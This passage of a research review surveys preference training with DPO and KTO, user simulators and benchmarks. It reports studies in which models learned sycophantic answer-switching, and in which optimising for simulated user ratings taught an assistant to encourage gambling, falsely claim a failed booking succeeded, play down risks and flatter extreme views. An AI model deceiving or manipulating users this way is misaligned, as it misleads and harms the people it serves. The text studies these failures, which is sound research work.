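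Chosen answers from a model much weaker than the student gave smaller gains, but once the model that wrote them was about as good as the student, using a better one added little. This result qualifies Pan and colleagues' finding that DPO depends mainly on the quality of the chosen answers.

Two of the 21 datasets made the student worse. In both, the chosen answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected answers from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. During training, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers both fell, an effect that Razin and colleagues describe as likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both answers are better than the student's own, because the student then learns to avoid good answers.

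Adding more data can also stop improving scores. In Ettinger and colleagues' tests with size-based pairs, scores on AlpacaEval 2 and a set of logic puzzles peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, were still rising. They therefore tuned the size of the dataset.

Finally, a model that is better overall can still be worse in some respects. Qwen2.5 3B resisted 57.6% of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, while the 1.5B model resisted 71.1%. Training Tülu to prefer the 3B model's answers lowered Tülu's resistance from 90.1% to 74.7%. Geng and colleagues attribute this drop to the larger Qwen model being less resistant than the smaller one. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.2 3B resisted more jailbreaks than the 1B model, yet training Tülu to prefer the 3B model's answers also lowered its resistance,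 to 82.0%.

### Longer answers and the 100-token limit

Training on Olmo 3's preference data also made the model write longer answers. The chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the judged pairs, and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the size-based pairs. Judge models tend to rate long answers higher, and Qwen3-32B writes longer answers than Qwen3-0.6B. Size-based labels don't always favor longer answers. In Geng and colleagues' best dataset, the rejected answers were slightly longer on average (777 tokens against 709), possibly because the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the limit.

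The loss function already corrects for length in one way. Olmo 3 uses a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{\ell_\theta(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\ell_\theta(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right]\right), \qquad \beta = 5.$$

This is equivalent to an ordinary coefficient of 0.1 for a 50-token response and 0.01 for a 500-token response. Long responses therefore can't dominate the loss just because small changes add up over many tokens. But the policy can still learn to write long answers if most chosen answers are long.

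Ettinger and colleagues therefore filtered the data as well. In the chat and multi-turn parts, they kept only pairs whose two answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens, whereas some other developers limit the ratio of the lengths. They left the other parts unfiltered because longer answers help with reasoning tasks.

After DPO, the model trained with this limit wrote much shorter answers and scored lower on some benchmarks, particularly the maths tests MATH and AIME. In informal comparisons, the team almost always preferred the shorter answers, so they accepted the lower scores. But after reinforcement learning, the model with the length limit scored higher than the one without it, and its training was more stable.

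The Olmo 3 paper attributes the result for the 7-billion-parameter model to the cap of about 8,000 tokens on responses during reinforcement learning, since a model that wastes fewer tokens can do more reasoning within the cap. This is plausible but untested. A direct test would be to repeat the comparison with a higher cap and check whether the advantage shrinks.

### TurnWise: separating conversation skill from general skill

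Only 4% of the pairs come from simulated conversations, so it is hard to tell from ordinary benchmarks whether they helped. A low score on a multi-turn test might mean that the model handles conversations badly or just that the questions are hard. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these explanations by asking the same question with and without a conversation before it. Four of its five authors also worked on Olmo 3.

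Each test conversation ends with an instruction from AlpacaEval. This instruction follows up to seven earlier turns, which are generated questions on related subjects with answers from a GPT-4 model. Every question makes sense on its own, so the final instruction means the same with or without the earlier turns. GPT-4.1 judges the model's final answer in two ways.

- TurnWise-Absolute compares it with GPT-4's answer to the instruction alone. If the model's score is lower than its ordinary AlpacaEval score, the conversation has made its answers worse.
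- TurnWise-Self compares it with the model's own answer to the instruction alone. A win rate below 50% means that the model tends to answer worse after a conversation.

Olmo 3 Instruct 7B scored 42.2 on AlpacaEval, 36.8 on TurnWise-Absolute, and 38.9 on TurnWise-Self, which compares a model against itself. GPT-5 Chat scored 83.5 on TurnWise-Absolute but only 40.2 on TurnWise-Self.

The two measures don't always agree. Llama 3.1 8B did 2.4 points better on TurnWise-Absolute than on AlpacaEval, yet scored only 40.2 on TurnWise-Self. One possible reason is that only TurnWise-Absolute corrects for length. If a model writes shorter answers late in a conversation, a judge biased toward long answers would give it a lower TurnWise-Self score even if the answers were just as good.

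Graf and colleagues then made new training conversations for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, using prompts from WildChat. Their main method, TurnWiseData, resembles synthetic context. GPT-4.1 wrote user turns to precede the original prompt. These were either paraphrases of the prompt, to imitate a user who wants another attempt, or related questions, to imitate one who is exploring a subject. It wrote each turn independently. The researchers also made self-talk conversations in which the simulated user changes an earlier instruction, asks for clarification or builds on something the assistant said. As in Olmo 3, a strong model and a weak model wrote the two final replies.

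The table shows the results of adding these pairs to Olmo 3's single-turn preference data. "Mixed" means TurnWiseData and self-talk together.

| Added pairs | TurnWise-Absolute | AlpacaEval 2 | TurnWise-Self |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 42.8 | 35.0 |
| 10,000 mixed, cut to one turn | 38.6 | 50.1 | 38.9 |
| 10,000 mixed | 38.7 | 44.9 | 40.9 |
| 10,000 TurnWiseData | 39.1 | 43.8 | 41.2 |
| 20,000 mixed | 43.4 | 44.7 | 44.2 |

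The additions barely affected the model's scores for general knowledge and instruction following. SFT on similar conversations raised the TurnWise-Self score more, from 30.1 to 42.9, but lowered the knowledge score from 66.7 to 61.4 and the instruction score from 81.3 to 76.7.

The control in the second row cuts each added conversation to its first user turn, so it adds chat data but no multi-turn conversations. It gained 3.9 points on TurnWise-Self, while the full conversations gained 5.9. About two thirds of the improvement from 10,000 mixed pairs could therefore have come from more chat data. Graf and colleagues are right that this doesn't explain the whole improvement, but the remaining two points are a small difference, and each result comes from a single evaluation run. The result with 20,000 pairs is better evidence that the conversations help, though it has no matching control.

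The training and test conversations also have much in common. Most consist of self-contained questions on one subject. GPT-4.1 wrote the user turns and some of the chosen replies in the training data, and it also judged the test. TurnWise doesn't test whether an assistant can work out what "one" refers to when a user writes "no, the other one".

### Sycophantic agreement from neutral pairs

Blank and colleagues found a side effect of Olmo 3's preference data that none of these benchmarks would detect. They asked models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and then challenged correct answers with messages such as "Are you sure?" or "I checked the textbook and your answer is wrong." They call a switch to a wrong answer sycophantic agreement. Each model's rate is an average over 11 challenges and 1,000 questions that all the models in the study first answered correctly.

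The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 gave in 12.5% of the time after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after reinforcement learning. To find out which pairs caused the increase, Blank and colleagues repeated the DPO stage on subsets of the data. Training on the judged pairs alone led to a rate of 21.1%, and training on the size-based pairs alone led to 38.1%. The simulated conversations can't be the main cause, because the size-based set didn't include them.

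They then had other pairs of models answer the same prompts and trained a new student on each pair's answers. The table gives some of the results, with each teacher's own rate in brackets. All students started at 12.5%.

| Chosen model | Rejected model | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
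| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |

With the original pair, DPO made the student give in almost three times as often as Qwen3-32B, the model whose answers it was trained to prefer. DPO had also raised the use of bold headings well above the chosen model's level.

Their proposed cause follows from the way DPO explains labels. As in Pan and colleagues' formula, what counts is how much more common a response is among the chosen than among the rejected. If model $C$ writes every chosen response and model $R$ every rejected one, the reward that best fits the labels is therefore

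$$r(y) = \log\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}.$$

This reward is high for anything that $C$ is more likely to write than $R$, whether or not it makes the response better. Qwen3-32B gives in about 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, so the implied reward for giving in is roughly log 22.5, or 3.1. Across all the students, the log ratio of the teachers' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates.

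The comparison of training methods fits this account. SFT, which trains only on the chosen responses, raised the rate to just 21.3%. Six other methods, which learn from the contrast between good and bad responses, raised it to between 32% and 45%.

However, the teachers' sycophancy can't explain all the results. Qwen3-14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B, yet preferring its answers doubled the student's rate, and reversing the labels halved it. For this pair, the effect follows the teachers' size instead. The same regression with the ratio of the teachers' parameter counts as the predictor gives an $R^2$ of about 0.8 on the published results, so size predicts the students' rates at least as well as sycophancy does. The results for the OLMo-2 models, the smaller of which is more sycophantic, fit Blank and colleagues' explanation better, but the effects are small. Some other difference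 between large and small models may also make the student more willing to change its answer.

Under either explanation, the choice of teachers changed the student's behaviour even when the prompts stayed the same. This also held for a second model family, Tülu 3. Its original judged pairs lowered its sycophancy rate from 11.4% to 7.0%, while pairs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B on the same prompts raised it to 27.0%. The decrease also counts against Blank and colleagues' suggestion that sycophancy is a feature of preference learning itself.

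### Why checking single pairs would miss it

Judged individually, the pairs discourage sycophancy, so a reviewer who read them one by one would find nothing to remove. Users correct the assistant on a fact in only 11 conversations in the dataset, and the chosen reply doesn't give in to a false claim in any of them. Blank and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 rate how far each response agreed with the user's views. It found agreement in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time.

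An invented example shows how a dataset can still carry the trait. Suppose a harmless turn of phrase, typical of models that give in easily, is more common in the chosen response in 51% of pairs and in the rejected one in 49%. A reviewer who checks 200 pairs would expect a split of 102 to 98, which looks like chance. Over 125,000 pairs the surplus is 2,500, about seven times what chance would typically produce, and the whole surplus affects training. Blank and colleagues haven't identified any such feature, so what carries the signal remains unknown.

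Attempts to filter out the source of the sycophancy suggest that it is spread thinly across the preference data. One method compares the model's internal activations before and after DPO and removes the pairs that push in the same direction as the change. In earlier work, removing 30,000 pairs this way reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%. Here, removing 60,000 had little effect. Another method selects the pairs whose influence on the model most resembles that of an instruction to yield to pressure. Sycophancy was less than three points higher after training on the top 25,000 of these pairs than after training on a random 25,000.

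The amount of data had a much clearer effect. With randomly chosen size-based pairs, the student's rate was 14.3% after 10,000 pairs, 27.3% after 50,000 and 33.0% after 100,000. A student trained on a small pilot dataset could therefore pass a sycophancy test that it would fail after training on the full dataset.

Developers can look for this problem by testing the two teachers before generating data and the student after training. Blank and colleagues recommend teachers with similar rates of sycophancy, which in practice means having a judge choose among answers from many models. A developer who tested Olmo 3 only with challenges that named a particular wrong answer would have concluded that DPO made no difference, because the model gave in to them 97.5% of the time after SFT and 96.7% after DPO. The problem can arise without a user who rewards it, unlike the manipulation that models can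 learn from simulated users' ratings, so making the simulated user more realistic wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

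## Do simulated users train assistants that real users prefer?

In Olmo 3's preference data, simulated users only supplied the context for a pair. In methods such as CollabLLM, they also affect which reply is preferred, so the result depends more on how well they imitate real users. Most evidence for these methods comes from tests in which a language model also plays the user. For a more direct test, Suh and colleagues trained the same assistant against different simulators, kept everything else fixed, and asked 283 people which version they preferred.

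### One assistant, four simulators

All four simulators are versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Each receives a one-line summary of what the user wants, which another model wrote from a real WildChat conversation. The assistant doesn't receive the summary.

- The basic role-playing simulator uses CollabLLM's prompt and writes every user message, including the first.
- A second role-playing simulator takes the first message from the real conversation and writes only the later ones.
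- A third also starts from a real message but draws a persona at random. The user may be impatient, type carelessly or ask for something impossible, such as a check of their mailbox.
- The fine-tuned simulator learned from the user's side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations. It starts from a real first message, and it can end the conversation, which the role-playing simulators almost never do.

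The assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, talks to the simulator for up to five exchanges. Two judge models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral Small 3.1, then rate its helpfulness from 0 to 10, given the user's goal. Their average rating is the reward, and GRPO compares the rewards of five conversations that share a starting point. Each training run uses roughly 100,000 simulated conversations.

An assistant can learn the preferences of the judges that reward it, so for the main benchmark Suh and colleagues used a majority vote of three other judges: GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

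### What people preferred

Each participant wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement on a topic they picked from a list. Two anonymous assistants answered every message side by side. The participant chose the better reply, explained why, and continued the conversation from it for at least five turns. Participants made at least 450 such choices for every pair of assistants.

The assistant trained with the basic role-playing simulator won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, counting ties as half a win. The 95% confidence interval runs from 46.5% to 54.9%, so a large improvement is unlikely. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant (54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% with the one trained with the role-playing simulator.

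The assistant's 58% win rate is a real but modest lead. Participants often described its replies as more personal and more attentive to the conversation, though some found them too long. They liked the complete drafts from the assistant trained with role-playing, but often found them stiff and full of bullet points.

The human study left out the two better role-playing simulators. The basic role-playing simulator differs from the fine-tuned one in both its first and later messages, so the study can't separate the effect of the first messages from that of the later ones.

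### Where the advantage comes from

WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 real conversations held out from WildChat, gives a fuller comparison. The assistant writes the last reply in each conversation, and the judges check it against about 11 requirements written for that conversation. When two assistants are compared, the one that meets more requirements wins. The figures are percentages.

| Simulator used in training | Win rate over untrained assistant | Requirements met |
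|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.1 |
| Basic role-playing | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| Role-playing, real first message | 59.9 | 56.6 |
| Role-playing, real first message and persona | 61.3 | 57.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 68.4 | 61.5 |

The fine-tuned simulator leads the basic one by 13 points. Real first messages account for 4.5 of those points, about a third, and a developer can get such messages from a public dataset without training a simulator. Personas add 1.4 points, which is within the margin of error. The remaining 7.1 points are the fine-tuned simulator's lead over the best role-playing one. The ranking was the same with a smaller assistant of 1.5 billion parameters.

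The choice of simulator mattered most for open-ended tasks. Training with the fine-tuned simulator instead of basic role-playing raised the share of requirements met by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing, 11.8 in role play and 10.2 in editing. There was no significant difference in maths or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success on those tasks depends mostly on whether the assistant can solve the problem, which talking to a more realistic user doesn't teach.

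Using a stronger model as the role-playing simulator didn't help much. With personas, the trained assistant's win rate over the untrained one was 61.3% with Qwen2.5-14B, 60.0% with the newer Qwen3-14B and 63.3% with Qwen3-32B. Larger fine-tuned simulators did help, with win rates of 67.9% at 7 billion parameters, 68.4% at 14 billion and 75.0% at 32 billion. This is probably because a stronger assistant model role-playing a user writes more fluently but no more like a real user, whereas a larger fine-tuned model predicts real users' messages more accurately.

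WildBench probably favours the fine-tuned simulator somewhat, because both draw on WildChat users. The human study is a useful check on this bias because its participants came from elsewhere.

A developer who has enough real conversations to fine-tune a simulator could also train the assistant on them directly. Suh and colleagues tried this by having the assistant write single replies to real WildChat histories, which the same judges scored. On WildBench, this assistant was about even with the one trained against the fine-tuned simulator, winning 49.3% of comparisons, and it beat all three assistants trained with role-playing. WildBench matches how this assistant was trained, since it also asks for one reply to a fixed history. In simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher on a 100-point scale. The two assistants were not compared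 by people, so it remains unclear whether the simulator is worth the extra effort.

### Testing with an unfamiliar user

Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulators it hadn't trained with. The table gives selected average ratings from the training judges, rescaled to 0–100. The second fine-tuned simulator learned from other WildChat conversations, mostly with newer assistants.

| Simulator used in the test | Untrained | Trained with basic role-playing | Trained with role-playing and personas | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
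|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

When the basic role-playing simulator plays the user in testing, the choice of training simulator seems not to matter, because the trained assistants all score between 87.6 and 88.7. Their scores differ more with the other simulators, especially the less cooperative fine-tuned ones. With the fine-tuned simulator, the differences also grow as the conversation goes on. A developer who trains and tests with the same role-playing simulator, as many earlier projects did, would miss these differences.

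Suh and colleagues propose testing across simulators as a practical substitute for a human study. This method ranks the assistants well but can greatly overstate improvements. The assistant trained with basic role-playing gained about 12 points with both fine-tuned simulators, yet people liked it no better than the untrained one. The shared training judges may explain part of this discrepancy.

All of these results come from online reinforcement learning, so we can only infer how they apply to fixed preference pairs. An assistant in online training can keep finding behaviour that a particular simulator makes easy to reward, whereas a fixed dataset contains only what the developer collected. A poor simulator may therefore do less harm through fixed pairs. But the pairs would still come from conversations with unusually clear and patient users, and DPO can't add the missing difficult exchanges.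 The fine-tuned simulator would probably still do better, though perhaps by a different margin.

### How simulated customers differ from real ones

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulators with people on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an assistant handles airline and retail customers by following company policies and changing database records. A language model normally plays the customer. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators, using GPT-5.2 as the assistant both times.

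Their User-Sim Index combines six scores, each from 0 to 100:

$$\text{USI} = \frac{D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100\,(1-\text{ECE}) + E}{6}.$$

The four $D$ scores cover communication style, how the user gives information, how they ask for clarification, and how they react to errors. Each is an average over several measures, such as the share of polite messages. For a measure with value $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, the score is

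$$100 \cdot \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}.$$

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, so it scores 2 × 15.3/(49.0 + 15.3), or about 48 out of 100, on that measure.

ECE, the expected calibration error, compares how often the assistant succeeds with simulated and real customers. Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five bands of difficulty, take the gap between the two success rates in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of tasks in its band. $E$ measures how closely the simulator's answers to a survey after the conversation match people's, and is 100 when the ratings agree exactly.

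The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Simulated customers were wordier and more polite than people, and quicker to volunteer details. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. The assistant succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and on up to 77.8% with simulators.

Stronger models weren't reliably better simulators. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Claude 3 Haiku scored 61.8 and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2. OpenAI's models were an exception, with scores rising from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1.

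Fine-tuned simulators did poorly here. UserLM-8B, the WildChat-based simulator from *Flipping the Dialogue*, scored 62.0 and sometimes spoke as if it were the customer service agent. A τ-bench customer has to follow detailed instructions about names, orders and conditions, which people in open-ended chats don't do, and Zhou and colleagues attribute the low scores to weak instruction-following. The result seems to contradict Suh and colleagues, though they expect their own simulator to do poorly on τ-bench for similar reasons. Training simulators on real users' conversations seems to help when those users were doing something close to the target task.

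The index also measures how closely simulated users resemble real ones, not how useful they are for training. It compares averages, so a simulator could score well on many measures even if all its users were alike. The human data is limited too, because participants were playing customers with assigned problems and might have been less patient if their own flight had been cancelled.

### What generous ratings do to score margins

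Zhou and colleagues examined GPT-5.1's survey answers in detail. Its overall ratings of the assistant were higher than people's by 18% of the scale, and its ratings of how human the assistant seemed were higher by 55%. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the assistant had completed the task. They found similar patterns in other models.

A simulator that rates too generously can shrink the margin between two replies' scores, because ratings have a ceiling. Suppose people would give two replies 2 and 4 out of 5, and the simulator halves each reply's distance from 5. The replies then get 3.5 and 4.5, and the margin falls from 2 to 1. A filter that requires a margin of 1.5 would discard this pair even though people see a clear difference. If the simulator instead added the same amount to every rating, the margins would stay the same, and so would the preference pairs.

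A smaller margin also makes wrong labels more likely. If each rating carries random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the worse reply gets the higher rating about 0.2% of the time at a margin of 2 and about 8% at a margin of 1. With the margin halved, REFUEL, which learns from the size of the difference, would also learn a preference half as strong as it should be. And if a pipeline labels every reply rated 4 or higher as chosen, generous ratings will cause it to include replies that people would consider mediocre.

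Inflated ratings do the most harm when the simulator overrates some kinds of reply more than others. If it adds two points to a polite refusal and half a point to a blunt but complete answer, it can rank the refusal higher even when people prefer the answer. The τ-bench results don't show how often this happens, because Zhou and colleagues compared ratings of one assistant's conversations, not of alternative replies to the same message. To find out, a developer would need people and simulators to rank the same pairs of replies.

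### Three ways to train a better simulator

Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a simulator to predict what a particular user wrote next, but many other messages would have been just as plausible. Two of the three newer methods therefore reward the simulator for writing messages that a model can't distinguish from a real user's. The third also teaches the simulator to rate the assistant.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, work with Ash, their company's mental health chatbot. They fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on real users' sessions, then train a second model, the discriminator, to estimate after every user message how likely it is that the session is real. If $p_t$ is that probability after message $t$, the message's reward is

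$$r_t = \log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} - \log\frac{p_{t-1}}{1-p_{t-1}}.$$

A message gets a reward of about 1.39 if it raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.8, and about −1.39 if it lowers it from 0.5 to 0.2. The simulator writes eight alternatives to the messages with the highest and lowest rewards. Zhu and colleagues pair a better alternative with a worse one and keep the pair only if the better one has a positive reward and the worse one a negative reward. They use DPO on these pairs to train a new simulator, then repeat the process with a new discriminator.

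The simulators were tested by comparing how often 14 versions of the chatbot made mistakes, such as dismissing a user's feelings, with simulated users and with real ones. The correlation between the two error rates rose from 0.53 after fine-tuning to 0.82 after two rounds of DIAL, then slipped to 0.78 after the third. An untrained Llama model prompted to play the user reached 0.63. With only 14 versions, the 95% confidence interval around 0.82 runs from about 0.51 to 0.94, so the improvement is promising but uncertain.

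The discriminator's final accuracy was about 53% on the first message, about 75% overall and close to 90% by the 25th turn, so long simulated sessions remained easy to recognise. Zhu and colleagues describe this accuracy as near random, which is true only of the first message. GPT-5 identified the chatbot's mistakes, and no people judged the simulated users.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, give a judge model a user's earlier messages and two possible next ones, one real and one simulated. The judge's score $s$ runs from 1, when it is sure which message is real, through 4, when it can't tell, to 7, when it is sure that the simulated message is the real one. The reward is

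$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}.$$

The cap at 5 removes any extra reward for seeming much more human than the real user, which simulators had learned to do in early experiments. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trains first on real messages and then on this reward with GRPO.

Wang and colleagues then asked 360 people to pick the real message from each pair. For chats with an assistant, they picked the simulated one 57% of the time, compared with 49% when the simulator had only been fine-tuned. For Reddit comments, the figures were 50% and 41%. A perfect imitation would be picked 50% of the time, so the 57% result (plus or minus five points) suggests that the simulated chat messages seemed slightly more human than real ones. The reward allows this, since a score of 5 still earns more than a 4. The simulator may exaggerate traits that people expect in human writing, as PersonaFactory's simulated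 users did with slang and emoji. The test covered only single messages, so it can't show whether the simulator stays believable through a long conversation.

In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) have the simulator assess the assistant before writing each user message. The assessment includes a private thought, a rating from 1 to 5 and, where relevant, a few words of feedback. A user who rephrases a question may be dissatisfied without complaining, and a simulator trained only on messages has no direct way to record that. The WildChat logs don't include users' thoughts, so Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred them from what each user wrote next.

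Naous and colleagues compared the simulated ratings with people's ratings from 909 conversations about maths and writing. The correlation was 0.38 for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma simulator and 0.24 for the same-sized model prompted to play a user. At 27 billion parameters, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.34, and the difference wasn't significant. These correlations are moderate, so a single simulated rating is weak evidence that a person would prefer one reply to another.

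Using the simulator's own rating as the reward makes a separate judge unnecessary and cuts the computation for reinforcement learning by more than half. Naous and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen assistant this way. It met 41.4% of the requirements on WildBench, up from 28.8% before training. When a separate judge supplied the reward, the assistant met 39.8% after training with a prompted simulator, 40.6% with an ordinary fine-tuned simulator and 41.1% with the new simulator.

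They consider these results consistent with those of Suh and colleagues, but the effect is much smaller. Here the fine-tuned simulator beat the prompted one by 0.8 points. In Suh and colleagues' experiment with the same assistant, it beat the role-playing simulator that also began with real messages by 5.1 points. The newer study used smaller simulators, and its conversations contained only two simulated user messages, so a more realistic user had little chance to make a difference. Each figure also seems to come from a single training run, so a gap of less than a point could be chance.

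Latent feedback is the most directly useful of the three methods for making preference pairs, because it produces ratings as well as messages. DIAL has the best evidence that it predicts how a chatbot will fail with real users, and Turing rewards have the best evidence that they produce believable messages. Nobody has yet asked people to compare assistants trained with any of the three methods.

### Why did CollabLLM's users see an improvement?

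In Wu and colleagues' user study, CollabLLM raised the share of top-rated documents by 17.6 points over the base model. Suh and colleagues used CollabLLM's simulator prompt and much of its study design, including the three kinds of writing task, but found no benefit from role-playing.

If Wu and colleagues divided their 201 participants evenly, the 95% confidence interval for this gain runs from about 1 to 34 points, so the true improvement could be quite small.

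The training tasks and scoring also differed. CollabLLM was trained on document writing, and part of its reward was for interactivity. Suh and colleagues trained their assistant on the full range of WildChat requests, with a helpfulness rating as the only reward. CollabLLM's training therefore encouraged questions more strongly, and its user study required participants to answer them.

The two studies also asked people to judge different things. Wu and colleagues' participants worked with one assistant and rated the document at the end, while Suh and colleagues' participants chose between two replies at every turn, without knowing where either would lead. In that format, a clarifying question can easily lose to a complete draft, even if it would have led to a better document. Zhang, Knox and Choi suspect the same weakness in single-turn human labels.

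Finally, the assistants started from different models and learned from different replies. CollabLLM began as an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and learned from candidate replies written by GPT-4o, so some of its improvement may come from imitating a stronger model, regardless of which simulator ranked the replies. Suh and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter assistant learned only from its own replies. The GPT-4o text and the different ways of measuring preference seem to me the most likely explanations, but neither study can test them.

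A decisive comparison would train four assistants from the same model, one for each combination of simulator (role-playing or fine-tuned) and scoring rule (CollabLLM's or the helpfulness rating). All four would learn from their own replies. A fifth would learn to imitate GPT-4o's replies without any simulated ranking, and the starting model would be the baseline. Each participant would use one assistant, stop when they liked and rate the finished document. A separate group would compare replies turn by turn. Detecting a ten-point difference in the share of top ratings with 80% power would take about 390 people per assistant. Repeating the four combinations with DPO on pairs collected once would show whether the fine-tuned simulator's advantage holds when training on fixed datasets.

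## Training on simulated approval

A more realistic simulator doesn't guarantee a better assistant, because real users sometimes approve of replies that are bad for them. An assistant trained on a faithful simulation of those users would learn to give such replies, even if every step of the pipeline worked as designed. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is the main demonstration of this. The simulated users in its experiments rewarded sycophancy directly, whereas Olmo 3 picked it up from neutral pairs.

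### KTO: learning from single ratings

Chat products collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on single replies. DPO can't use these directly, because it needs two replies to the same prompt and the user has usually seen only one. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024) introduced a loss that needs only one reply per prompt, labelled good or bad. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point.

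With $\ell_\theta(y)$ for the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model, as in DPO, the loss for a single reply is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{good}} = \lambda_D\Big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(\ell_\theta(y)-z_0)\big)\Big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{bad}} = \lambda_U\Big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-\ell_\theta(y))\big)\Big].$$

The reference point $z_0$ takes the place of the rejected response. It roughly estimates how far the policy has moved from the reference model overall. The method computes it by pairing prompts with replies to other prompts in the same batch. If the policy makes all replies of a certain kind more likely, $z_0$ rises too, so the policy has to learn what sets the good replies apart.

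Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, both weights $\lambda$ are 1, $z_0$ is 1 and a reply has a log-ratio of 2. A thumbs-up gives a loss of 1 − σ(0.1), or about 0.475, and a thumbs-down gives about 0.525.

KTO also gives less weight than DPO to labels that strongly disagree with the policy. If a reply marked good has a log-ratio 30 below $z_0$, it gets about 18% of the maximum weight in the update. A DPO pair that the policy orders wrongly by the same distance gets 95%. KTO's lower weight protects the policy from mistaken ratings, but Ethayarajh and colleagues note that it can also keep the policy from learning difficult but correct examples.

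The two weights $\lambda$ adjust for unequal numbers of good and bad ratings. In one test with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, KTO still beat DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples and raised $\lambda_D$ to compensate. In another, a Mistral-based model trained on a standard preference dataset scored 40.0% with DPO and 53.5% with KTO on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It scored 50.0% when KTO received only one reply from each pair. The labels in these tests came from splitting preference pairs, not from users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

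### The training loop

Williams and colleagues used KTO in a loop, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that had already had safety training.

1. Draw starting prompts from a pool written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
2. Have the current policy reply to each one. In some settings, the simulated user answers and the policy replies again.
3. Ask the simulated user to rate each reply from 1 to 10. The score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the simulator gives to each. Llama-3-8B-Instruct plays the user in three settings and GPT-4o-mini in the fourth.
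4. Label the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and discard the rest. Out of 160 conversations, this keeps ten of each.
5. Train the policy on the labelled replies with KTO, then return to step 1 with the new policy.

They derived the thumbs from ratings because the simulators were bad at giving occasional thumbs when prompted to.

The pool contained 128,000 prompts across four settings.

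| Setting | Prompts | The user's situation | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | 76,800 | Wants to give in to a problem such as gambling or anger | To encourage the harmful behaviour |
| Booking | 12,800 | Wants a booking, but can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice | 25,600 | Is unsure whether to try something risky | To play down the risks |
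| Politics | 12,800 | Asks a question that reveals a political leaning | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model behaved well on almost all prompts, except for some of those asking for advice. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme with further training. This is surprising because the loop can only reinforce replies that the policy happens to sample, and safety training discouraged the replies that these users rated highest.

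The result doesn't seem to depend on the model or the loss. Harm also rose sharply in Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. An earlier version of the loop, which used SFT on the highest-rated conversations, produced similar behaviour, but more slowly and less reliably. So preference pairs built from the same ratings would probably carry the same risk.

### Singling out susceptible users

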